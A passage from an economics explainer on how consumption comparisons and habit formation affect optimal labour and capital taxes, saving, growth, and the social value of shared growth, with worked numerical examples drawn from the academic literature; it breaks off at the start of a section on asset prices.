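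People may also differ in whether they compare at all. In Barnett and colleagues' model, people get extra utility from consuming more than the average, and they choose whether to work hard enough to do so. The most able do, while the rest take more leisure. Greater inequality can lead more people to seek this extra utility and increase average working hours.

Their simplest utility function implies, oddly, that people who have dropped out of the race should be taxed at a higher rate than those still in it. Suppose half of the population is in the race, and each dollar above the average is worth an extra 50 cents to them. When average consumption rises by a dollar, each of them loses 50 cents, which is 25 cents per head of the whole population. A dropout values their own last dollar at $1, so their m is 25%. Someone in the race values it at $1.50, so their m is about 17%. Dropouts envy nobody,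 but their m is higher because their spending raises the average as much as anyone else's and they get less out of it.

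## Why does an internal habit need no corrective tax, and when does that fail?

An internal habit needs no corrective tax if people look ahead, because the person whose spending raises the standard also bears the harm.

### The consumer's own condition

Take the catching-up model of Ljungqvist and Uhlig and let the reference level, x, follow the person's own consumption instead of the average. People then add hours of work until

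(c − x)^(−γ) = A/θ + α(1−φ)μ.

The last term is the cost of a higher standard, which now falls on the person who spends. As before, μ is the utility lost from next year on for each dollar of higher reference level:

μ = β(c₊₁ − x₊₁)^(−γ) + βφμ₊₁.

The first part is next year's loss, and the second is the part of the higher standard that carries over into later years.

Ljungqvist and Uhlig's planner obeys the same two equations, with average consumption in place of c. They describe the best outcome under an external habit as the solution to "a social planner's problem with habit formation". People with an internal habit solve that problem for themselves, so the outcome without a tax is already the best one.

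Suppose α = ½, β = 0.97, γ = 2 and φ = 0, and workers with an external habit choose 2,000 hours a year at $30 an hour. With an internal habit, the same workers would choose about 1,435 hours and consume about $43,100, which is also what the planner would choose for either group. A government that mistook the internal habit for an external one and taxed earnings at 48.5% would reduce their hours to about 1,030 and make everyone worse off.

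If everyone is identical, each person's own past consumption equals the average, so the same history of work and consumption gives the same satisfaction under either habit. The planner therefore has the same goal for both groups, which differ only in what they would pay for more consumption. In the example, an extra dollar of consumption adds a dollar's worth of satisfaction this year and takes away 48.5 cents' worth next year. A person with an internal habit values it at 51.5 cents, as the planner does, but a person with an external habit values it at the full dollar.

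The result also holds when people earn different amounts. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman's *Positional preferences in time and space* (2014) studies a government that redistributes through an income tax. The best marginal tax rates change when people compare their consumption with other people's current or past consumption, but not when they compare it with their own past consumption.

### People who underestimate how fast they adapt

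The argument assumes that people foresee how their standards will change. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that people usually predict the direction of the change correctly but underestimate its size. They call this projection bias because people project their current tastes onto the future.

In one experiment, office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some would get it in the late afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry. In that group, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten lunch. Other studies find a similar error about lasting changes. People who were not on dialysis guessed that life on it would rate 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while dialysis patients rated theirs 0.56. None of these studies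 directly measures how well people foresee getting used to a higher income, so applying the findings to consumption is an extrapolation.

In the model, people predict next year's utility as a weighted average of what it will be and what it would be if their standard stayed where it is today. Let f be the weight on actual utility, so that f = 1 means perfect foresight and f = 0 means people expect no adaptation. Suppose someone has $180,000 to spend over three periods, with no interest and no discounting. Their standard starts at zero and moves halfway towards their actual consumption each period, and they have log utility from whatever they consume above it. They would spend the money as follows.

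| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees all adaptation (f = 1) | $30,000 | $55,000 | $95,000 |
| Foresees half (f = ½), plan in period 1 | $38,500 | $56,900 | $84,600 |
| Foresees half (f = ½), actual | $38,500 | $59,000 | $82,500 |
| Foresees none (f = 0) | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The person with perfect foresight starts with low consumption so that it can keep rising above the standard. The person with no foresight spreads the money evenly, but by period 3 has a standard of $45,000 and enjoys only the $15,000 above it. The person who foresees half of the adaptation spends more in period 2 than planned, because the standard has risen more than expected. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that this is one reason households save less than they intend.

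The loss from the mistake rises steeply with its size. Someone who foresees none of the adaptation is as well off as a person with perfect foresight and about $130,000 to spend, a loss of about $50,000. Someone who foresees half of it loses about $4,800.

A tax can correct the error in the working model too. With a one-year lag and constant productivity, the planner values an extra dollar at 1 − αβ times its immediate value, and the person values it at 1 − fαβ times. People should therefore keep a share (1 − αβ)/(1 − fαβ) of what they earn, which makes the corrective tax rate

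(1 − f)αβ / (1 − fαβ).

With α = ½ and β = 0.97, the corrective tax rate is 32% for people who foresee half of their adaptation. It is 48.5% for those who foresee none, the same as for an external habit, because in both cases people treat next year's standard as unaffected by their own spending.

*Habit formation and labor supply* (Cremer, De Donder and colleagues, 2010) studies the same problem over a working life and old age. People who don't foresee their habit save too little when young and then have to work longer than if they had foreseen it. If people have log utility and a fifth of early consumption turns into a later need, a 40% tax on early consumption and none on later consumption leads them to save the right amount. Cremer and colleagues also find that this tax can conflict with redistribution if the government can't tailor lump-sum payments to each person. It should then tax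 a good less if the people who most need the money spend a larger share of their income on it.

The case for these taxes depends on trusting the older self's judgement over the younger self's. Cremer and colleagues do so because people come to regret their earlier choices. They also assume that the government knows how strong the habit is, which is a lot to assume when people themselves get it wrong.

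Experience doesn't seem to correct the bias. In an experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people bidding for objects on behalf of buyers offered too little because they underestimated how attached the owners were. They learned to bid more over five rounds, but made the same mistake with the next object. But prompting people to think carefully about adaptation has sometimes improved their predictions of what life with an illness would be like. If similar prompts worked for spending, they would reduce the need for a tax without discouraging spending by people who already plan well.

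### Tastes inherited from parents

A person may also foresee the harm perfectly but not live to suffer it. In *Optimal growth when tastes are inherited* (de la Croix and Michel, 1999), children get used to their parents' standard of living and later judge their own consumption against it. The habit is internal to the family but not to any one person in it. Adults weigh consuming more now against saving for their own old age. They ignore the effect of their consumption on their children, because parents in the model are selfish.

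The planner subtracts the children's loss from the value of the parents' consumption. In the paper's example, the children's consumption counts only above 0.65 times what their parents consumed. If the planner gives the next generation's welfare a weight ω relative to this generation's, the loss cancels a share 0.65ω of the marginal value of the parents' consumption in the steady state. The government can correct for this loss with a saving subsidy, funded by lump-sum taxes, that gives savers 1/(1 − 0.65ω) times the market return.

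With ω = 0.99 this is 2.8 times the market return, and with ω = ½ it is about 1.5 times. These returns are over a whole generation. If a generation lasts 30 years, the subsidy adds about 3.5 percentage points a year when ω = 0.99 and 1.3 when ω = ½. De la Croix and Michel prove that the subsidy is always positive, even if a higher return would lead people to save less.

Without a subsidy, the model can go through cycles. As the economy grows, each generation of adults starts out with higher aspirations than the last, but wages rise more and more slowly as capital accumulates. Eventually adults cut their saving to keep up the standard of living they grew up with, and the economy shrinks until a generation with lower aspirations starts saving again. In the example, steady-state output is 36% higher under a planner with ω = 0.99 than in the untaxed economy, and 9% higher with ω = ½. Inherited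 aspirations don't explain all of this gap. De la Croix and Michel show that these aspirations don't affect the planner's long-run capital stock, which depends on ω and would generally differ from the market's even without them.

The policy also makes some people worse off. A tax that prevents someone from overspending through projection bias benefits that same person later in life, but here the benefits go to people not yet born. In de la Croix and Michel's simulation of an economy that starts out poor, the policy makes two of the early generations worse off and all later ones better off. The right size for the subsidy therefore depends on how much the planner cares about future people as well as on the strength of the habit.

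This reason for a subsidy also depends on how much parents care about their children. If parents gave their children's welfare the same weight as the planner does, they would count the children's loss as their own, and the reason would disappear. De la Croix and Michel leave the study of altruistic parents to later work but suggest that such parents might consume less to make their children less demanding.

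### A government that cannot commit to future taxes

Governments also tax income to redistribute it, and an internal habit can affect how they should do that even when it needs no corrective tax. Guo and Krause (2008), in *Optimal Nonlinear Income Taxation with Habit Formation*, study two workers over two years, one with a higher wage. The government can see what each earns but not their wages. If it taxes the high-wage worker too heavily, that worker can earn less and pass for the low-wage worker. The usual solution is a marginal tax rate of zero on the high-wage worker and a positive rate on the low-wage worker, which makes imitating the low-wage worker less attractive.

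If the government can fix the taxes for both years in advance, an internal habit doesn't change this solution, because each worker already allows for the effect of the first year's spending on the second.

If the government can't commit, it can learn from the first year's earnings who has the higher wage. In the second year it can charge that worker a fixed sum, which doesn't discourage work. The high-wage worker expects this and will reveal their wage only if the deal is good enough overall.

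A government that redistributes between workers may give more to those who consumed more in the past, because they have higher standards. Suppose each worker's standard in the second year is half of what they consumed in the first. If the low-wage worker consumed $40,000 and the high-wage worker $60,000, their standards are $20,000 and $30,000. With $130,000 to divide, the government gives them $60,000 and $70,000, so that each has $40,000 above their standard. If the high-wage worker had consumed $62,000 in the first year, the government would have given them $70,500, ignoring changes in how much either works. The high-wage worker already weighs the higher standard when deciding how much to earn and spend, so the extra $500 is an added reward for consuming more in the first year.

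The government can therefore encourage high-wage workers to reveal themselves by subsidising their last dollar of earnings in the first year, which makes their marginal tax rate negative. The rate on low-wage workers could be positive or negative. Neither rate is meant to correct overconsumption. With an external habit based on past consumption, the government would also want to restrain spending. If it can commit, this raises both groups' first-year rates. If it can't, restraining spending may conflict with getting high-wage workers to reveal themselves, and either rate could be positive or negative.

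Whether governments can commit is debatable. Guo and Krause note that countries don't redesign their income taxes often, but also that no government can bind its successors. They mention a proposal to shore up US Social Security partly by raising taxes in 2045, which few people would expect a government to do just because an earlier one had promised it. The model also assumes that workers and the government can't save. Most tax systems don't subsidize high earners, and Guo and Krause conclude that internal habits move the theory further from practice.

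### Habits that are partly internal and partly external

People probably compare their lives both with their own past and with their neighbours' lives. Suppose a share f of the reference level comes from a person's own past consumption and the rest from average consumption. Each person then takes into account only a share f of the harm from raising the reference level, just as they would if they foresaw only that share of their own adaptation. The same formula therefore gives the corrective tax, which the table shows for β = 0.97 and a one-year lag.

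| Share of future harm that people count (f) | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (internal and fully foreseen) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ¾ | 5.7% | 19.1% | 46.4% |
| ½ | 10.7% | 32.0% | 63.4% |
| ¼ | 15.3% | 41.4% | 72.2% |
| 0 (external, or not foreseen at all) | 19.4% | 48.5% | 77.6% |

The tax doesn't fall in proportion to the external share. When half of the habit is external and α is 0.5, the tax is 32%, about two-thirds of the rate for a fully external habit. The harm to others is half as large, but people also value an extra dollar less because they subtract the harm to themselves. The tax is the ratio of the two, so it falls by less than half. It is higher if people also underestimate their own adaptation. If half of the reference level comes from a person's own past and they foresee only half of their adaptation to it, they count a quarter of the total harm, and the tax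 is 41.4%.

These rates correct how much people work. In *Equilibrium Efficiency in the Ramsey Model with Habit Formation*, Gómez (2007) fixes working hours, so people choose only how much to save. The outcome in steady growth is then efficient for any mix of the two habits, and a constant tax on consumption does not change behaviour. While the economy is still adjusting, for example after a war has destroyed part of its capital, the outcome is efficient only if the habit is entirely internal. In *Consumption Externalities, Habit Formation and Equilibrium Efficiency*, Alonso-Carrera, Caballé and Raurich (2004) also model capital accumulation. With preferences in the difference form, they find that comparison with others makes the growth path inefficient only when this comparison interacts with people's own habits.

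## Do external habits also distort saving and growth?

Even if comparison with others makes people consume too much, they do not necessarily save too little, and the economy does not necessarily grow too fast. Money saved today pays for later consumption, which people will also compare with their neighbours'.

### The saving condition

Suppose that everyone works fixed hours and chooses only how much to save, and that savings earn a return r. Saving a dollar costs a person its marginal utility today, u₁, and brings 1 + r dollars next year, when each is worth u₁′. With β as the discount factor, people save until

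u₁ = β(1 + r) × u₁′.

The planner values a dollar of consumption at (1 − m) times its private value. If the externality share is m this year and m′ next year, the planner's condition is

(1 − m) × u₁ = β(1 + r) × (1 − m′) × u₁′.

When m and m′ are equal, they cancel, and the planner saves exactly as much as people do on their own. Suppose both are ½ and the return is 5%. Someone who puts off $1,000 of spending has $1,050 to spend a year later. The planner counts the sacrifice as $500 and the gain as $525, which is still 5% larger. The planner therefore chooses the same growth rate as the market, although growth is worth only half as much to the planner as to each person.

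Arrow and Dasgupta (2009) prove in *Conspicuous Consumption, Inconspicuous Leisure* that with fixed hours and identical households, the market follows the planner's path if and only if m is the same at every level of consumption. The two usual formulas meet this condition because m always equals α in the difference form and η in the ratio form. Hendrik Houthakker had suggested to Arrow about fifty years earlier that conspicuous consumption might encourage saving as well as spending. For example, buying a better car on credit raises your consumption relative to your neighbours' this year but lowers it while you repay the loan.

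Arrow and Dasgupta think this may help explain why surveys find that people care how they compare with others, while studies of their spending find little sign of it. But m is also constant in the difference form, where people do copy their neighbours' spending, so a lack of copying needs another explanation.

Comparison can also change the growth rate without making it wrong. Gómez (2010), in *The welfare cost of external habits*, uses a model in which the return on capital stays at 8% however much capital people accumulate. People discount the future at 5% a year and have the ratio form with γ = 2 and η = ½. The long-run growth rate is

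(8% − 5%) / (γ + η(1−γ)) = 3% / 1.5 = 2% a year.

With comparison, people choose consumption growth of 2%. Without it, they would choose 3%/2, or 1.5%. They save more because, when γ is above 1, their neighbours' rising consumption makes their own future dollars more valuable to them. The planner also chooses 2%. Shared growth satisfies people less, so the value of a further dollar falls more slowly as everyone gets richer, and it is worth providing more for the future.

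The result fails if m changes over time. If comparison matters more in richer societies, as Turri suggests, m would rise with growth. If m rose from 30% to 50% over 50 years, 1 − m would shrink by about 0.7% a year, and the planner would treat a 5% return as about 4.3%. People would then save too much and the economy would grow too fast. If m fell as people got richer, they would save too little.

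### When people choose their hours

Liu and Turnovsky (2005), in *Consumption externalities, production externalities, and long-run macroeconomic efficiency*, find that an external habit causes no long-run distortion if people's working hours are fixed, but matters more the more readily people adjust their hours. As in the models without capital, people work too much if they compare their consumption, but not their leisure, with that of others.

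Extra work then leads to extra capital. Once an economy settles down, people have saved until the return on capital just offsets their impatience. That return depends on capital per hour worked, so capital per hour ends up the same however much people work. If everyone works 10% too much, capital, output and consumption all end up 10% too high. Arrow and Dasgupta prove that this happens whenever people compare consumption but not leisure. People still save the right share of their income.

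Turnovsky and Monteiro (2005), in *Consumption Externalities, Production Externalities and Efficient Capital Accumulation under Time Non-separable Preferences*, estimate how much larger than efficient the economy becomes with external habits. In their main example, η is ½, γ is 2.5, and the reference level closes about a fifth of its gap with average consumption each year. People left to themselves spend about 32% of their time working, while the planner would choose about 22%. Hours, capital, output and consumption are all 48.5% above the planner's levels. In both cases people consume 78% of output, and the long-run growth rate is the same because it depends only on technology and population. The 48.5% gap depends on people being very willing to change their hours, and it would be zero if hours were fixed.

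Turnovsky and Monteiro also calculate the taxes that would correct this. In the long run, the government can add a 71% tax to the price of consumption goods, return the revenue in equal payments, and leave earnings and capital income untaxed. The tax takes 42 cents of every dollar people spend, which is m in this example. Because it applies equally to spending now and later, it gives people no reason to save more or less.

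### When the standard takes time to adjust

Under steady growth, the harm from spending stays proportional to the benefit even when the reference level lags behind consumption, so m is constant and still cancels. But m can change while an economy recovers from a shock. Alvarez-Cuadrado, Monteiro and Turnovsky (2004), in *Habit Formation, Catching up with the Joneses, and Economic Growth*, find that comparison with others' past consumption changes both the path an economy takes to its steady state and how fast it gets there.

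Gómez measures how much harm this does by simulating the loss of 10% or 25% of the capital in the model with the 8% return. In the ratio form, raising the reference level does less harm when consumption is low relative to it. Consumption is low relative to the reference level just after the loss, so m starts low and rises as the economy recovers. The planner would therefore let people consume more in the early years, when their consumption harms others less. People don't take this harm into account, so they consume less than the planner would choose for about ten years and more than the planner would choose after that.

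After a 10% loss of capital, the mistake at first harms people as much as a 0.9% cut in their consumption would, and after a 25% loss, as much as a 2.4% cut. Later gains offset nearly all of this harm. Over the whole future, the net harm is equivalent to losing 0.001% of consumption after the smaller capital loss and 0.01% after the larger one, or about 60 cents and $6 a year for someone who consumes $60,000. With the difference form, there is no harm. Gómez also tries a formula that makes people consume too much at first instead of too little, and the total harm is again tiny.

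Alonso-Carrera, Caballé and Raurich (2006), in *Welfare Implications of the Interaction between Habits and Consumption Externalities*, find that the market path is inefficient when other people's consumption and a person's own habit-adjusted consumption are not perfect substitutes. In the difference form they are perfect substitutes, because each extra dollar the neighbours consume offsets a fixed amount of one's own consumption.

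### Young and old side by side

In the models so far, everyone is alike and lives forever, so a dollar spent by one person harms others as much as a dollar spent by anyone else. Abel's 2003 paper on taxes drops this assumption. People live for two periods of 30 years each, working in the first and living on their savings in the second, so the young and the old are alive at the same time and compare themselves with each other. Saving moves a dollar of spending from a person's youth to their old age. If a dollar spent by the old does a different amount of harm than a dollar spent by the young, the two shares no longer cancel.

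In both periods, people's utility depends on the ratio of their consumption to a reference level. This level is a geometric average of what the young and the old currently consume, and it can include the other generation fully, partly or not at all.

The planner in this model has to decide how much capital the economy should have. The answer is a version of a standard result called the Modified Golden Rule:

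ω × R = G^(γ + η(1−γ)).

ω is the weight the planner gives to the next generation's total welfare relative to this one's, R is the gross return on capital over a generation, and G is the productivity growth factor over the same period. The planner adds capital, which lowers its return, until the equation holds. In Abel's illustration, γ is 4, productivity grows by 1.8% a year, and the planner discounts later generations by about 1% a year. The required return is 8.5% a year if people don't compare their consumption with others', but 5.6% if η is ½. A planner who takes comparison into account therefore wants more capital, for the same reason as in Gómez's growth model.

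The planner must also decide how to divide each year's consumption between young and old. When people don't compare their consumption with that of others, and the economy has the right amount of capital, they respond to the market return by dividing their lifetime consumption as the planner would. When they do compare, the young and the old each ignore the harm that their spending does to the other group.

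Abel shows that two policies together solve both problems. One is pay-as-you-go social security, in which each young worker pays a fixed sum that goes straight to the old. The other is a tax on capital income, whose revenue the government returns to the old in equal payments. Social security controls the amount of capital and the capital tax controls the division of consumption between generations, the reverse of what one might expect. A pension paid for by the young reduces saving, because the young have less to save and less need to, so changing its size changes the amount of capital. The capital tax then makes saving for old age less attractive and shifts consumption towards the young.

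The right rate for the capital tax follows from the saving condition. Let m_y be the externality share for a young person's dollar and m_o the share for an old person's. Abel's formula for the tax rate τ amounts to

1 − τ = (1 − m_o) / (1 − m_y).

The government should tax income from capital if only the young mind what the old consume, which makes m_o larger than m_y, and subsidise it if only the old mind what the young consume, which makes m_y larger. The saving subsidy in de la Croix and Michel's model comes from such an imbalance, because only the middle-aged compare themselves with their parents. Abel points out that the right policy would be a tax if only the old did.

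If everyone counts equally in the reference level, the sign of the tax on capital income depends on how patient the planner is. A planner who discounts the future as people do sets the tax at zero. A more patient planner taxes capital income because they give more weight to those born later, who are the young in any given year. The harm that the old do to the young then matters more, so m_o rises above m_y. A more patient planner also has reason to want more capital, but can get it by making the pension smaller.

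In Abel's illustration, people discount the future by about 2% a year and the population grows by 0.7% a year. The table shows the results when everyone counts equally.

| Weight on comparison (η) | Required return on capital, per year | Old person's consumption ÷ young person's | Tax on yearly income from capital | Transfer from young to old, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% | 0.927 | 0% | 7.0% |
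| 0.25 | 7.0% | 0.922 | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 0.917 | 2.7% | 3.5% |

For comparison, US Social Security taxes were about 5% of national output in 2001.

With η = 0.5, losses to others offset about 49.1% of the value of a young person's last dollar and about 51.2% of an old person's. Because these shares are so close, the tax is only 4.3% of everything a saver gets back after 30 years, equivalent to a 2.7% tax on the yearly income from savings. When Abel varied the other assumptions one at a time, the tax was highest, at 9.4%, with γ = 2. In that case the transfer also reversed, and the old paid the young 2.8% of output. Faster productivity growth doesn't change the 4.3%.

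So even when comparison cancels half the value of every dollar, it justifies only a small tax on saving. Abel calculated his numbers for an economy with steady growth and fixed working hours, so they leave out the much larger distortion in the choice between work and leisure.

### When investment and invention benefit others

Markets can also undervalue growth, because someone who builds a factory or invents a product usually can't charge for everything that other people gain from it. In the saving condition, people respond to the return r that they receive, while the planner uses the higher return that society receives. If m is constant, it still cancels, but the gap between the two returns remains, so people save and invest too little.

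Turnovsky and Monteiro include this effect. In one example, a 10% increase in the whole economy's capital raises each firm's output by about 2%, on top of what the firm's own capital adds. With no comparison between people, capital is 68.5% below the planner's level and output is 50.6% below. When they add comparison with η = ½, people work too many hours, but the economy still has too little capital and output. The right response is to subsidise income from capital by 57% and tax consumption. The size of the subsidy doesn't depend on how strongly people compare themselves with others, so comparison is no reason to cut it. However, the size of the spillover is an assumption, and they regard the evidence for such spillovers as less conclusive than the evidence that people compare.

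The case is less clear when growth comes from new products. Doi and Mino (2006), in *A Variety-Expansion Model of Growth with External Habit Formation*, divide a fixed number of workers between making existing goods and inventing new ones. Each invention makes later ones easier, but the original inventor earns nothing from that benefit. People also judge their consumption of each good against how much of it others have been buying. The only seller of a good knows that selling more today will raise buyers' standards for it and reduce later demand, so it charges more and sells less. Some of the workers who would have made the good do research instead. Doi and Mino conclude that the market may not do too little research, and that subsidising research doesn't necessarily speed up long-run growth. These results depend on people having a separate standard for each good and on companies planning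 around it.

### Which choices comparison distorts

The condition for saving is a special case of the general rule that comparison distorts a choice between two things only if the externality share is larger for one than for the other. Arrow and Dasgupta illustrate this rule with two goods bought at the same time. It also explains why visible goods crowd out other goods in Quintana-Domeque and Turino's model, even when hours are fixed.

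The rule also applies to what a society gives up for growth. Suppose comparison cancels half the value of consumption and people don't compare their free time or safety. If a society consumed less now to consume more later, the planner would count half of both the gain and the loss, so people would make the right choice on their own. If it gave up free time or accepted a greater risk of death instead, the planner would count half the gain but all of the loss, and people might accept a trade that the planner would refuse.

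## How much less is shared growth worth to a planner than private choices suggest?

When everyone's consumption rises together, each person gains less than their own choices imply. An extra dollar for one person alone is worth u₁ to that person. If everyone gets a dollar, the average rises too, which adds the negative term u₂. Since m is −u₂/u₁, a shared dollar is worth

u₁ + u₂ = (1 − m) × u₁.

In the difference form, u₁ is (c − αC)^(−γ) and u₂ is −α × u₁, so m = α. In the ratio form, u₂ is −η × (c/C) × u₁. When everyone consumes the same amount, c/C is 1, so m = η.

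In *Discounting and Relative Consumption*, Johansson-Stenman and Sterner (2013) use the same sum, u₁ + u₂, for society's value of consumption and call m the "degree of positionality".

### From one dollar to a growth path

Growth over decades adds up many small gains. Let v(C) be the private value of an extra dollar when everyone consumes C, which is what an economist would infer from people's choices at that point. As consumption rises from C₀ to C₁, the planner counts (1 − m) × v(C) for each dollar along the way. If m is constant, the total is

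shared gain = (1 − m) × ∫ v(C) dC, from C₀ to C₁.

The planner therefore counts the same fraction of the gain whether the economy grows by 1% or a hundredfold. The fraction applies only to gains in consumption and doesn't measure how much people value being alive at today's standard of living.

If m rises as people get richer, using today's m overstates the value of long-run growth to the planner. Suppose that v(C) is 1/C, as with log utility, and that m rises steadily from 30% to 50% while consumption doubles. The planner counts 60% of the gain, but using today's m would give 70%.

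The formula also applies only to private values measured while everyone is getting richer. Take the difference form with α = ½ and γ = 2. If one person's consumption doubles from $60,000 to $120,000 and nobody else's changes, the part that counts toward utility triples, from $30,000 to $90,000. If everyone's doubles, it rises only to $60,000. The shared gain in utility is three-quarters of the lone gain, although m is ½. The ratio exceeds m because a further dollar of one's own is worth less to someone who has pulled far ahead of the neighbours than to someone whose neighbours have kept pace. A survey that asked people what they would give up to double their own pay would therefore need a different adjustment from data on market behaviour in a growing economy.

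Official measures of progress rarely adjust for people comparing their consumption with that of others. Genuine saving, for example, measures the change in a country's total wealth after subtracting wear and tear and the natural resources it has used up. Aronsson and Johansson-Stenman (2016), in *Genuine Saving and Conspicuous Consumption*, show that it needs an extra term for these comparisons unless taxes have already corrected the externality. Their example with US and Swedish data suggests that the usual version greatly overestimates the improvement in welfare.

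### What a shared doubling is worth

We can also measure shared growth by the raise that would benefit a person equally if no one else got one. In the ratio form, if everyone's consumption grows by a factor k, each person is as well off as if only their own consumption had grown by a factor k^(1−η). With log utility and η = ½, a shared doubling adds ½ × log 2 to each person's utility, as much as a 41% raise for that person alone. The equivalent raise is the same for any γ.

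In the difference form, the equivalent factor is k − α(k − 1), so a shared doubling with α = ½ is worth a 50% raise. The table gives more cases, calculated from the two formulas and not taken from any paper.

| α or η | Shared doubling, ratio form | Shared doubling, difference form | Shared tenfold rise, ratio form | Shared tenfold rise, difference form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 74% raise | 80% raise | 6.3 times | 8.2 times |
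| 0.5 | 41% raise | 50% raise | 3.2 times | 5.5 times |
| 0.8 | 15% raise | 20% raise | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |

The two forms give similar values for a doubling but not for a tenfold rise, so the choice between them matters more when growth is very large. In the ratio form with η = 0.9, a shared doubling is worth only as much as a 7% raise. At η = 1, which Abel excludes, it is worth nothing.

### When the standard lags behind growth

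If people compare themselves with what others consumed last year, m also depends on how fast the economy grows. Take the catching-up version of Ljungqvist and Uhlig's model with φ = 0, so that the reference level is α times last year's average. A dollar for everyone this year raises next year's reference by α, and people discount that harm by β. If consumption grows by a factor G every year, the part above the reference also grows by G, so a dollar next year is worth only G^(−γ) times as much as a dollar now. Therefore

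m = αβG^(−γ).

At G = 1 this is the steady-state tax rate that Ljungqvist and Uhlig derive. They don't consider steady growth, but the extension follows from their planner's conditions. With α = 0.8, β = 0.97 and γ = 2, m is 0.78 without growth and 0.64 when the economy grows by 10% a year. The planner therefore counts 22% of the private value of consumption without growth and 36% with it, because people will be richer next year and a higher standard will reduce their welfare less.

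This effect is stronger when the reference level adjusts more slowly, because more of the harm comes when people are even richer. For other values of φ, βG^(−γ) replaces β in the earlier formula for the corrective tax. The next table shows m for α = 0.8 and β = 0.97, again calculated from their conditions.

| Growth per year | φ = 0, γ = 1 | φ = 0, γ = 2 | φ = 0.8, γ = 1 | φ = 0.8, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
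| 0% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

If the reference level takes years to catch up with consumption and γ is 2, comparison reduces the value of consumption by only about a sixth in an economy that grows by 30% a year. If the reference level were based on current consumption instead, m would be 0.8 at any growth rate.

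m stays lower only while growth continues. Suppose everyone has consumed $60,000 a year for many years. With α = 0.8 and φ = 0, the reference is $48,000 and the remaining $12,000 counts. If consumption then rises permanently by 10%, $18,000 counts in the first year, but only $13,200 counts in each later year.

A sudden slowdown is worse. Suppose growth drops from 10% a year to 2%, with γ = 2. In the last fast year, m is about 1.19, so an extra dollar for everyone does more harm than good. It raises the standard for a year when people's consumption will be closer to that standard. A planner who saw the slowdown coming would want people to consume less at the end of the boom, even if the extra goods were free.

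Campbell and Cochrane checked whether extra consumption could be harmful in their stock market model by calculating the value of a dollar to someone with an internal habit. The value was positive however close consumption was to the reference level, so m is always below 1 in their model when everyone consumes a little more. Near normal conditions, the internal value is an almost constant fraction of the external one. The fraction falls in deep recessions and strong booms, when a change in consumption moves the habit more.

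### Risks taken alone and risks shared

Comparison also changes how much people dislike risk. Ljungqvist and Uhlig show that in the one-period difference form, a person's curvature is γ/(1 − α) for a gamble that affects only that person and γ for one that affects everyone equally. With α = ½ and γ = 2, the two values are 4 and 2.

Suppose a person's annual consumption is equally likely to be $54,000 or $66,000. If the risk is independent of other people's luck, that person would give up about 2% of average consumption, or $1,200 a year, to avoid it. If everyone's consumption rises and falls together, each person would give up only about 1%, or $600, to remove the risk for all, because a shared loss also lowers the standard people compare their consumption with.

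A person who alone escapes the shared risk may gain nothing. With α = ½, the part of your consumption that counts is $27,000 in the bad year and $33,000 in the good year. Suppose you secure a steady $60,000 while everyone else's consumption still swings. Your neighbours consume $66,000 in the good year, so only $27,000 of yours counts then, while $33,000 counts in the bad year. You face the same risk as before, with the good and bad years swapped. Ljungqvist and Uhlig find that when α is above ½, people would pay to keep their own consumption moving with everyone else's.

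The difference matters for growth too. In this example, a dollar becomes worth a quarter as much when everyone's consumption doubles. A researcher who measured a curvature of 4 from people's private gambles and applied it to the whole society would wrongly conclude that it becomes worth a sixteenth as much.

In the ratio form, the curvature of utility is γ for changes in a person's own consumption and γ + η(1−γ) for changes everyone shares. The second expression also appears in Gómez's growth rate and Abel's Modified Golden Rule. With γ = 2 and η = ½, the curvature for shared changes is 1.5. With log utility (γ = 1), the two curvatures are equal.

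Johansson-Stenman and Sterner apply this to climate policy, where economists often set the discount rate by the Ramsey rule, which adds a rate of pure impatience to curvature times growth. The rule gives 1.4% a year with the assumptions of the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, and 6% with those the economist Martin Weitzman discussed in 2007. If the curvature in these assumptions is individual curvature and m is ½, the difference form lowers the rates to about 0.75% and 4%. The ratio form leaves the Stern rate unchanged and lowers Weitzman's to 5%. A lower rate gives more weight to consumption far in the future, so an economist who corrected the curvature but left out the factor 1 − m would value future growth more highly than before.

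### Internal habits and double counting

A forward-looking person with an internal habit already values lasting consumption as the planner does, so multiplying that person's valuation by 1 − m would count the harm twice. With α = 0.8, β = 0.97, φ = 0 and no growth, 1 − m is 0.22 for an external habit. An economist who applied this factor to people with an internal habit would count only 5% of the value that consumption would have without the harm.

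If a habit is partly internal, the private value of growth must be multiplied by one minus the corrective tax rate to get its social value. This factor is about 0.37 if half of the reference level comes from a person's own past. The conversion therefore requires knowing how strong people's habits are and what share of the reference level comes from other people.

### Growth against things people don't compare

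The factor matters when a society trades consumption for something that people don't compare with what others have. Davis and Skott (2011), in *Positional goods, climate change and the social returns to investment*, give an example of such a trade over 50 years. An ordinary investment of one dollar earns 6% a year and grows to about $20.09 of goods, but it also does about $7.90 of environmental damage, which reduces its return to 5% a year. If m is ½, the planner counts only $10.04 of the goods but all of the damage, which leaves $2.14. A dollar spent on cutting emissions is therefore just as good if it brings $2.14 of environmental benefit after 50 years, a return of 1.5% a year.

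The required return depends heavily on m because it is calculated from the difference between two large amounts. Repeating their calculation with m = 0.3 gives 3.6% a year. With m = 0.6, spending on emissions cuts would be worthwhile even if it returned only 13 cents for each dollar spent.

Davis and Skott also criticise the common practice of fitting a single utility function to observed saving and returns, then using it to judge what is best for society. Such a function can match people's saving perfectly and still overstate how much growth is worth to them collectively.

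## Do asset prices show what growth is worth to society?

Because investors trade claims on future consumption, asset prices measure what growth is worth to one investor who takes everyone else's consumption as given, which is not necessarily what it is worth to society.

### What a bond price measures

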